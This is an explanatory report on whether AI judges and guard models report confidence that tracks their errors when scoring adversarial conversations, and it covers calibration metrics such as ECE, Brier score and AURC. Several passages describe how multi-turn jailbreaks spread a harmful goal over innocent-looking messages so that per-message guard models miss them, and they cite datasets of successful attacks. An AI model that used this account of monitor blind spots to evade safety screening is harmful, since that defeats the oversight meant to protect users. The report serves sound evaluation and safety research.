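# Do AI Judges Know When Their Own Judgements Are Unreliable? Confidence and Calibration in Judging Adversarial Conversations

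## AI judges, confidence reports and jailbreaks spread over many turns

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a text or conversation and returns a verdict, such as that a chatbot's reply is unsafe or that the second of two answers is better. Researchers and companies adopted AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive. They now use them to score benchmarks, measure how easily an attacker can talk a chatbot into giving dangerous help, and screen live conversations.

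A judge can also report its confidence in a verdict as a number between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the verdict is correct. This number is useful only if it tends to be lower when the judge is wrong. Conversations designed to mislead are a hard test of this, because the disguise that causes a wrong verdict may also remove the cues that would have lowered the judge's confidence.

### Three forms of judging

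In safety classification the verdict is yes or no. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes a response R and the prompt P that led to it and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it doesn't. The judge can also be a person, or a program that only searches the reply for refusal phrases. Some AI judges give a score first, often from 1 to 5, and the researcher picks a cutoff that turns the score into a yes or a no. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied different cutoffs to one judge's scores on the same set of replies and got 4.6% harmful with the cutoff at 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

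When there is no answer key, as with essays or advice, developers often show the judge a question with two answers and have it pick the better one. The reference label, which determines whether the verdict counts as right, is then usually a human preference. Features that have little to do with quality can sway the judge's choice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges in safety testing, cites an earlier experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

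Free-text interpretation is the most open of the three. The judge reads a whole conversation and writes down the user's goal. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses this task. Because the judge has no list of labels to pick from, a lucky guess is unlikely, and somebody has to decide whether two differently worded sentences state the same goal.

A general-purpose model can do any of these jobs if it is given written instructions, and is then called a prompted judge. A guard model is a language model that its developers have trained further on labelled examples, so that it marks text as safe or unsafe and does little else. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two points at which a service can use one. In prompt classification, the guard model labels the user's message, and in response classification, it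 labels the chatbot's reply. If the verdict is "unsafe", most guard models also name a category of harm, and the service can reject the message or block the reply.

Training fixes which categories of harm a guard model can flag, and these may not include the harm that matters in a given case. OpenAI's moderation classifier, for example, has no category for misinformation. When Wan and colleagues ran it on 1,040 chatbot replies, it missed 35 of the 48 that their human labeller had counted as harmful, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation. A prompted judge with written criteria came closest to the human labels. This is weak evidence for preferring prompted judges in general, because the labels came from one person and the prompted judges all used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed.

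### Attack success rate, a number that judges assign

In red-teaming, testers attack a chatbot to find out what it can be made to do. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge ruled successful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. Trained classifiers served as judges in 39 papers and prompted models in 35, with some papers using both. Only 13 papers used human annotation.

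The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked three chatbots and had four evaluators mark the results. For the human evaluation, ten people labelled each case and the majority vote decided the label.

| Who judged | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 80% | 88% | 70% |
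| GPT-4o, prompted | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | 100% | 94% | 96% |

When humans judged the attacks, the success rate was ten points lower against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against Llama-3-8B. The two rates were equal when GPT-4o was the judge, and OpenAI's classifier labelled nearly every attack a success.

Wan and colleagues found a similar spread with a weaker attack, but at lower success rates. Eight evaluators scored the same replies from two chatbots, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two chatbots. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which chatbot was more vulnerable. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, gave Llama-2 a higher rate than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant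 after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's classifier gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%).

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and all eight accepted 10, so they disagreed only on the remaining 112, about a ninth of the total. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the human labeller had counted as harmful. A judge whose confidence dropped on these harder replies would be very useful to whoever had to check its work.

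*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports bleaker results from comparing the verdicts of four published judges with 6,642 human labels on chatbot replies to attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The audit covers only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance figure would therefore be too harsh for ordinary traffic, but it applies to the suspicious replies that red-teaming studies report on. In one comparison, an attack that draws up to 10,000 replies per request looked strongest, but it came out weakest after a correction for the judge's false alarms. With so many replies, the judge was bound to flag a harmless one eventually.

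Adding more judges did not fix this. For several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong, so agreement between judges is a poor substitute for a judge that can report its own uncertainty.

A judge is wrong only relative to a particular reference label. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from an ideal standard, which is the decision an expert would reach about whether a response breaks the policy. They note that researchers want to know about the standard but observe only the judge. Human labels are also a substitute for that standard, and studies define harm differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot complied, even if the instructions it gave would have failed in practice. For fake news, Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence, so an absurd story about pirates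 might count as harmful in one study but not in the other.

### How a judge comes to report a confidence

A guard model's confidence usually comes from the same computation as its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Liu and colleagues take the probabilities of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives "unsafe" 0.72 and "safe" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, the verdict is "unsafe" and the confidence is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9.

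A prompted judge can be told to write its confidence as a number. Kim and colleagues instruct the judge to state the attacker's goal in one sentence and give a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0, lowering it if the conversation is ambiguous. The model generates this stated confidence as text, just as it generates the verdict, and the procedure does not guarantee that the number tracks the judge's chance of being right.

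Confidence reports help people choose which verdicts to check by hand, since checking all of them would defeat the purpose of having a judge. Suppose a judge assesses 10,000 conversations a day and gets 500 wrong, and staff have time to reread 1,000. If all the errors are among the 1,000 verdicts with the lowest confidence, the staff can find every one. If the errors have the same confidence as the correct verdicts, the staff will find about 50 and miss the other 450. The judge is 95% accurate in both cases, but its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones only in the first. This separation is different from calibration, which is how closely the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.

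In moderation, a guard model that wrongly labels a reply "safe" immediately lets it reach the user. Liu and colleagues warn that this error becomes more likely when conversations differ from the model's training data. Attackers deliberately create such conversations.

### Jailbreaks over many turns

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to give help that its developers have trained it to refuse. In the simplest case, the attacker puts everything into one message. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads or disguises the request over several messages, each building on the replies so far. *MultiBreak*, a recent collection of such attacks, describes them as mimicking natural conversation, which makes them more likely to get past a chatbot's safety training.

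Jailbreaks spread over many turns can work very well. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers up to 30 minutes per attempt against chatbots with special defences. The red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time, against defences that automated single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. About 92% of the red-teamers' successes on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. Li, Han and colleagues caution against comparing the two rates directly, because people and programs worked under different conditions, but the gap is large.

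A judge that rates messages one at a time may miss a multi-turn jailbreak, because no single message need look harmful. Ren and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 rate plain harmful requests and the messages of the multi-turn attacks they had built from those requests. It gave the attack messages a much lower probability of being unsafe. A judge that reads the whole conversation has to infer the purpose of the messages, which an attacker has a strong incentive to make look innocent.

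A harmless invented conversation shows the difficulty. Over an afternoon, a user sends a chatbot five messages. In the first two, the user asks how often the 6:10 train runs late on Fridays and how many folding chairs fit in a four-by-five-metre living room. In the next three, the user asks for a nut-free chocolate cake recipe, a way to hide one entry in a shared calendar, and a believable errand that would keep someone out of the flat for twenty minutes. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they show that the user is planning a surprise party for a flatmate.

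Now a judge gets the five messages and has to state the user's goal. It answers "Host a dinner for friends on Friday", with a confidence of 0.9. That goal explains the chairs and the cake but not the calendar and the errand, the two messages that reveal the secret. Suppose a person rereads every verdict with a confidence below 0.8. If the judge had reported 0.5, she would probably have spotted the party within a minute, but at 0.9 the mistake is recorded without review. A yes/no judge reading each message separately would have correctly marked all five as harmless, but its verdicts would not have revealed the party.

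A real multi-turn jailbreak obscures a harmful goal over the course of a conversation, and researchers have collected many such conversations. Li and colleagues released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 2,912 human-written prompts from 537 successful attacks but omits the chatbots' replies. For SafeMTData Attack600, a language model expanded single harmful requests from HarmBench into conversations of several turns. SafeMTData 1K, which has 1,680 dialogues despite its name, comes from a further 600 harmful requests. Ren and colleagues built it for safety training and inserted a refusal at the point where the chatbot under attack first gave harmful content.

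Every conversation in the three sets comes with its base objective, a one-sentence statement of the harmful goal behind it. Researchers can use that sentence as the reference label for a free-text judge, identify which of the judge's readings were wrong, and check whether it reported lower confidence in those.

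## What it means for a judge to know that it may be wrong

Researchers can mark a judge's verdicts right or wrong, then check whether its confidence gave any warning of the mistakes. A judge can pass one check and fail another because confidence has several properties that vary separately.

### Accuracy, calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. A judge has an accuracy even if it never reports a confidence.

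Calibration has an exact definition, which Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give for classifiers. Applied to a judge, it is:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a judge is calibrated, 80% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This condition applies to groups of verdicts, so a single verdict can't show whether a judge is calibrated.

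Average overconfidence, the judge's mean confidence minus its accuracy, is a cruder comparison because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A negative value means the judge is underconfident on average. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence in half its verdicts and 50% in the other half, but is right 70% of the time in both. Its average overconfidence is zero, even though it is badly calibrated.

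Psychologists use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes measures of how closely a person's confidence follows their accuracy from one trial to the next. Sensitivity doesn't depend on how high the confidence is overall. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence for every correct answer and 99% for every incorrect one, and so has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration.

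Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to the information the judge had. A judge that can barely tell harmful conversations from harmless ones also has little information for rating its own verdicts, so low sensitivity may only reflect a hard task. Servajean and Servajean therefore compare a model's confidence ratings with those an ideal observer could have produced from the same evidence. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored between 0.5 and 1 on three two-choice tasks. On one task, detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's ability was more than double that of the other two models, but the differences in efficiency were too small to be conclusive.

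The ratio needs a task with two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that it is not well defined for open-ended answers, which would include a free-text statement of a user's goal. The paper instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct.

In the two-choice version, "information" means only what the judge extracted from the transcript, as shown by its performance. A judge that overlooks the calendar request in the surprise-party conversation may make full use of what it noticed and still report 0.9 for the wrong goal. A judge with high efficiency can therefore still be fooled by an effective disguise.

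### Doubt about the conversation and doubt about the verdict

The probability that a conversation is harmful is different from the probability that the judge's verdict is right, which is its confidence. If a yes/no judge always picks the more probable label, its confidence can be calculated from the probability of harm. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1, the verdict is "safe" and the confidence is 0.9. An operator who mistook the 0.1 for low confidence would send some of the judge's most confident verdicts for review.

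The two numbers differ when a service uses a cautious cutoff. If it flags every conversation with a probability of harm above 0.2, a conversation at 0.3 gets the verdict "unsafe", which has only a 30% chance of being right. The cutoff may still be sensible, since a missed attack can do more harm than a false alarm.

The gap can be much wider with free-text verdicts. A judge may be 95% sure that a user wants something harmful but only 40% sure which harmful thing. If its verdict states the specific goal, its confidence should be 40%.

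### Three judges that are right equally often

Three hypothetical judges each state the user's goal in 100 conversations, 50 short and 50 long. Each is right 60 times. Judge A reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. Judge B reports 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Judge C reports 0.8 for every short conversation and 0.4 for every long one, and is right on 40 of the short ones and 20 of the long ones. Staff can reread 40 verdicts per judge, starting with the lowest confidence and choosing at random among ties.

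| Judge | Average confidence | Calibrated? | Errors found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes | 16 on average |
| B: never below 0.85 | 0.91 | No | 40 |
| C: lower on long transcripts | 0.60 | Yes | 24 on average |

From judge A's confidence scores, an operator can correctly predict how many verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. Judge B is overconfident by 0.31, and an operator who reread only the verdicts scored below 0.8 would never catch one of its mistakes. With some labelled examples, though, the operator would soon notice that the verdicts scored 0.85 are wrong and could raise the threshold. Adjusting judge A's scores would not help in this way, because every 0.6 would become the same new number. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration in determining whether a judge knows which verdicts are wrong.

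Judge C is calibrated, and its confidence helps the staff, but only because long transcripts happened to be harder to judge. Among the long transcripts, its confidence doesn't distinguish its 20 right verdicts from its 30 wrong ones. If its operator used it only on long jailbreak conversations, it would behave like judge A, but with a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Its calibration would fail if a new kind of attack changed how often it was right on long transcripts.

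### When the transcript leaves the goal open

Suppose the surprise-party conversation stops after three messages, which ask about a late train, folding chairs and a nut-free cake. Suppose also that half the people who send those three messages are planning an ordinary dinner, 30% a child's birthday and 20% a surprise party. The judge answers "Host a dinner".

If a verdict is wrong whenever it differs from what the user wanted, even the best possible judge will be wrong half the time here, and it should report a confidence of 0.5. Examining itself more closely wouldn't help, because the transcripts it judges correctly are word for word the same as the ones it judges incorrectly, so no confidence report could separate them.

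"Wrong" could also mean going beyond what the transcript supports. Under this meaning, "host a dinner" is a mistake in every case, and the ideal judge answers with high confidence that the goal is not yet clear. Either meaning is defensible, but whoever writes the judge's instructions has to choose one. A jailbreak dataset with the base objective as its reference label uses the first meaning, because the base objective states what the attacker set out to get, whether or not the messages reveal it. A judge may therefore make some errors on such a dataset that no reader could have avoided.

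The reference labels can be wrong too, and this can distort conclusions about self-knowledge. Cacioli at first reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognize answers embedded in longer sentences. With corrected labels, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

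### When competent raters disagree

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. A task is ambiguous if there is too little context to infer what the speaker intends, as in the shortened party conversation. It is vague if a concept in it is poorly defined, as "harmful" often is. Two careful people can agree on what the user wanted and what the chatbot replied, but still disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

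*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists items on which language-model annotators disagreed most, including harmless replies to unsafe requests, slightly unethical replies, and replies that sound like refusals but comply. Humans often disagree about conversations too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge giving yes/no ratings matched the most common human label 75.5% of the time when two of the five raters had chosen it, and 80% when three or four had.

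Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared the labels that three language models and three human annotators gave to HarmBench conversations. The models, working from detailed written definitions, were unanimous more often than the humans in all three categories of harm. A review of 91 cases in which the two majorities disagreed about the user's intent found two systematic kinds of human mistake. Better definitions and training can therefore remove part of the disagreement. Unanimity is still weak evidence that a judgement is right, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed.

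When careful readers still disagree, a majority vote makes a poor reference label. Suppose 60% of competent raters would call a reply unsafe. In a large panel, "unsafe" will almost always win, so a judge predicting the majority label should report a confidence near 1, while a judge predicting the label of one randomly chosen rater should report 0.6. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an oracle that reports the exact share of people choosing each answer. Measured against the majority label, the oracle had perfect accuracy, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier with 74% accuracy had a gap of only 0.14, so it looked better calibrated.

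Recalibration, which uses labelled examples to adjust confidence numbers after the fact, can make this worse. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which raters split 70 to 30 on a group of cases. Standard recalibration on majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual raters' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

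If "right" means agreeing with a randomly chosen competent rater, the ideal judge should report a confidence of 0.5 in whichever label it picks when raters are evenly split. Defining "right" as matching the majority label doesn't help in these cases, because chance decides which side wins. But a judge should also report 0.5 if it hasn't understood the conversation and is guessing between two labels. The operator needs to tell these situations apart, because a second reader may well resolve the judge's confusion but would only add another vote on a split case.

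One remedy is to let the judge and the human raters say that both answers are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows why a forced yes or no loses this information. An even split could mean that half the raters firmly believe "yes" and half firmly believe "no", or that every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. No amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases, but a "Maybe" option with clear instructions can.

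The loss can affect which judge a developer chooses. Across the 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models in the published version of the study, judges selected by the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the multiple-answer method. Guerdan and colleagues did not know how often the human raters would have accepted both answers, so they tried a range of assumed rates, and 31% was the worst case they found. Their method requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly apply to free-text statements of a goal.

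### From tracking to knowing

Even where right and wrong are clear, it takes several steps to get from "the judge's confidence tracks its correctness" to "the judge knows when it is unreliable". The argument can be set out like this:

1. On a set of test cases, the judge reports higher confidence in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones.
2. The same will be true of the conversations it meets in use.
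3. Its confidence depends on how it arrived at each verdict, and not just on features of the conversation that any reader could see.
4. A judge whose confidence depends on its own chance of error in this way knows when it is unreliable.

A benchmark can establish only the first premise directly.

Confidence that predicts correctness on test cases may not do so in real use, because the link between the two varies by subject. When Cacioli tested four small models on trivia questions, every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict when other models would be right. These predictors transferred well to new models but less well to new sets of questions. This matters for adversarial conversations because attackers have a strong incentive to look for unfamiliar cases.

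A judge's confidence may also depend on its prompt. Kim and colleagues, for example, instruct the judge to hedge on ambiguous conversations. If a judge responded by subtracting 0.2 from every confidence score, its average confidence would fall but its sensitivity would stay the same. If it hedged only on transcripts that looked complicated, it would be a version of judge C.

A model that almost always claims to know the answer can seem better at judging its own knowledge than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to several models and asked them separately whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash said yes 96.3% of the time, and its yes or no matched whether it answered correctly on 90.7% of the questions. Saying yes every time would have matched on 92.7%, because that is how many questions it answered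 correctly. On a measure that corrects for this habit, where 0 is chance and about 1 is moderate, it scored 0.68, while GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Can another model predict the errors just as well?

There is a different objection to the premise that a judge's confidence depends on how it reached its own verdict. Some questions look hard to everybody. Park and colleagues point out that people often report low confidence on a question that looks hard, whether or not they know the answer. A judge could do the same, and its confidence would then track its errors even if it had no special knowledge of itself.

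Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to its own state by comparing its reports on that state with a second model's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the standard that a model with such access should report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information.

Xiao and colleagues applied this kind of test to correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' successes better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material. When the predictor saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves,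 because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well. Stronger evidence comes from a much smaller model trained on the past successes and failures of eight models, which separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones far better than Llama's own confidence did.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests could hide real self-knowledge. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a signal that one model will fail also predicts that another will. The models they studied had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. To get around this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three small models and tested the classifiers on questions that one model got right and another got wrong.

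Among those questions, a model's own internal states predicted its success on the factual ones slightly better than another model's states did. In a run that included a fourth, larger model, the advantage averaged over the network's layers was at most about 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends on the problem itself.

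Neither study tested AI judges. Inferring a user's goal seems closer to the maths case, because most of the evidence is in the transcript. If so, a judge should have little private knowledge of its errors. The classifiers also read internal states directly, and a signal in those states may not appear in the confidence the model reports.

There is better evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But a judge could correctly predict that it would call a conversation safe without knowing that this verdict was wrong.

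### Knowledge without inner awareness

The last step of the argument depends on what "knows" means. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that there is no agreed definition of metacognition in language models. In psychology, the term covers monitoring, such as judging how likely one is to be right, and control, such as changing strategy as a result. A confidence report is a form of monitoring.

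Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, count a model's report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that an observer couldn't work out from the input, and the model represents something about those states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. They also point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold, and be reliably correct without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which reviews evidence on both sides, likewise concludes that accurate self-reports are often not enough to establish introspection.

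Cacioli defines monitoring functionally, to mean only that an internal signal distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. This requires neither inner awareness nor a separate system that tracks the one producing the answers. Singh and colleagues accept that researchers can define their target this way, and object only to treating functional success as proof of the stronger kind of introspection.

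The functional definition is enough for someone deciding which verdicts to reread. A judge that lowers its confidence on exactly the transcripts it misreads is useful, even if it relies on cues that another model could also detect. The second-model test still matters, because if an outside model predicts the errors better, the operator should use that model's estimate instead of the judge's.

Under the functional definition, a judge "knows" when it is unreliable only on the kinds of conversation where its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Good results on trivia questions, or on jailbreaks that its developers have already seen, therefore do not show whether it knows when it is unreliable on jailbreaks disguised in a new way.

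## How a judge's confidence is scored

To score a judge's confidence, researchers record two numbers for each verdict. The first is the confidence the judge reported, and the second is 1 if the verdict matched its reference label and 0 if it didn't. All the common measures use these numbers, but different measures can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

For example, two invented judges each give 100 verdicts and get 60 right. Judge A still reports 0.60 every time. Judge B now reports 0.95 on 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 0.85 on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Staff who reread judge B's 50 verdicts at 0.85 would find 35 of its 40 errors. If they reread 50 of judge A's verdicts, picked at random, they would find about 20 of its 40 errors.

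### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of verdicts, and n_b is the number in bin b. The last two terms are the bin's accuracy, meaning the share of its verdicts that are right, and its average confidence. All of judge A's verdicts fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Judge B's ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.85| = 0.30.

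An operator can take a judge's confidence scores at face value if the ECE is low. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that nobody can gain by reinterpreting perfectly calibrated forecasts before acting on them. For decisions with payoffs from 0 to 1, someone who trusts miscalibrated forecasts loses at most twice the ECE on average. But an ECE of 0 doesn't show that confidence is informative, as judge A's constant confidence of 0.60 illustrates.

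ECE is also hard to measure, because the result depends on the bins. With a single bin, it is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. An example from Gopalan and Hu also applies to judges. If a judge is right half the time and always reports 0.5, its ECE is 0. If it instead reports 0.501 when it is right and 0.499 when it is wrong, its confidence has barely changed, but its ECE jumps to 0.499, because verdicts at 0.501 are now always right and verdicts at 0.499 are always wrong. Ten equal bins also give 0.499, since 0.5 is the border between two of them. With eleven equal bins, both confidence values fall into the middle bin and the result is 0.

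Chance pushes the usual estimate of ECE up. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because random noise in a bin counts as a gap whether it raises or lowers the accuracy. A calibrated judge that gives ten verdicts at 0.8 will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, and the expected gap is about 0.10. With a hundred verdicts it is about 0.03. An ECE of 0.05 from a small test may therefore be entirely due to chance. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator, however elaborate, can guarantee an accurate estimate of squared ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions. The choice of bins matters less for judges that state only a few round numbers, because each number can be its own bin.

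### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over all verdicts of (confidence − correctness)²

A verdict with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

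A Brier score means little without a baseline. Suppose a judge with accuracy a always reports a confidence of a. Each correct verdict scores (1 − a)², each wrong one scores a², and the average is a(1 − a). This is 0.24 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. A score of 0.12 would be very good for the first judge, but the second could get a lower, better score by reporting 0.9 every time.

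Judge A scores exactly its baseline of 0.24. Judge B scores 0.3025, so on this measure too it looks worse than a judge that can't tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The score can be split into three terms, which Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, sets out as follows:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Despite its name, it is a penalty, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when error rates differ greatly between confidence levels. Uncertainty is the baseline a(1 − a).

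For judge B, reliability is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.55², or 0.1525. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.30², or 0.09. The total is 0.1525 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.3025. Judge B's confidence helps distinguish its correct judgements from its wrong ones, which lowers its score by 0.09, but its inflated confidence raises the score by 0.1525.

An operator with labelled examples can remove that penalty by replacing judge B's confidence scores of 0.95 with 0.90 and those of 0.85 with 0.30. Judge B's ECE then falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.15. Recalibration can't improve judge A's Brier score of 0.24.

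If a yes-or-no verdict has a recalibrated confidence of 0.30, the opposite verdict must be right 70% of the time. Reversing judge B's 50 verdicts at that confidence would raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%. A free-text statement of a user's goal has no opposite, so when confidence is this low, the operator can only discard the statement or have someone review it.

The three-part split works only if several verdicts share the same confidence. If every value is different, Lane explains, resolution and uncertainty cancel out and the reliability term equals the whole score. The split therefore suits human forecasters, who tend to give round numbers such as 10% or 20%, and judges that do the same. A guard model's probabilities have to be binned first, which reintroduces the problems of ECE.

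Lane also describes a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors far more heavily. A single verdict with a confidence of 1.0 and a label of "wrong" makes the score infinite, which is a serious drawback if some labels are mistaken.

### Accepting only the confident verdicts

An operator who accepts only confident verdicts needs to know how many of them are wrong. For a threshold t:

error rate above t = (wrong verdicts with confidence of at least t) / (all verdicts with confidence of at least t)

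At a threshold of 0.9, the operator would accept 50 of judge B's verdicts, and 5 of those (10%) are wrong. None of judge A's verdicts would pass, so it has no error rate there. At a threshold of 0.8, all of judge B's verdicts pass and the error rate is 40%. Recalibration lowers the error rate at 0.8 to 10% without changing the verdicts or their order by confidence. Part of the difference between two judges at a single threshold may therefore reflect only how high their confidence scores tend to be.

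The measured risk also depends on the denominator. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the risk that an accepted verdict is wrong from the risk that a new case will end in an undetected error. For judge B at a threshold of 0.9, the first is 5 in 50 and the second is 5 in 100. The first matters to someone relying on a single accepted verdict, and the second to whoever is responsible for all the conversations.

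Comparing judges at the same coverage, the share of verdicts accepted, avoids the problem of high and low numbers. At 50% coverage, judge B has an error rate of 10% and judge A an expected error rate of 40%. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the most confident verdicts as coverage grows from almost nothing to 100%. The area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

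AURC = (1/N) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

R_i is the error rate among the i most confident verdicts, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error weighted by its rank in confidence, and that the weights average 1. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, errors are equally likely at every rank, so the expected AURC equals the error rate, which is the baseline for uninformative confidence. Judge A's AURC is 0.40.

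Judge B's AURC depends on how ties are handled. The formula assumes that no two verdicts have the same confidence, but judge B has two blocks of 50 tied verdicts. If the order within each block is random, the expected AURC is 0.19. If all tied verdicts are accepted together, as in a version that Zhou and colleagues give, it is 0.25. Judges that state round numbers produce many ties, so a published AURC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they handled them.

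Even perfect confidence can't bring AURC down to 0 for a judge that makes mistakes, because full coverage includes the wrong verdicts. For a judge that gets 40 of 100 verdicts wrong, the minimum is about 0.095. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is about 0.10 for judge B and 0.30 for judge A. Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that the excess still depends on accuracy.

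Raw AURC depends much more on accuracy. A judge with a 5% error rate and uninformative confidence has an AURC of about 0.05, far better than judge B's. Comparisons of judges on AURC should therefore include each judge's error rate.

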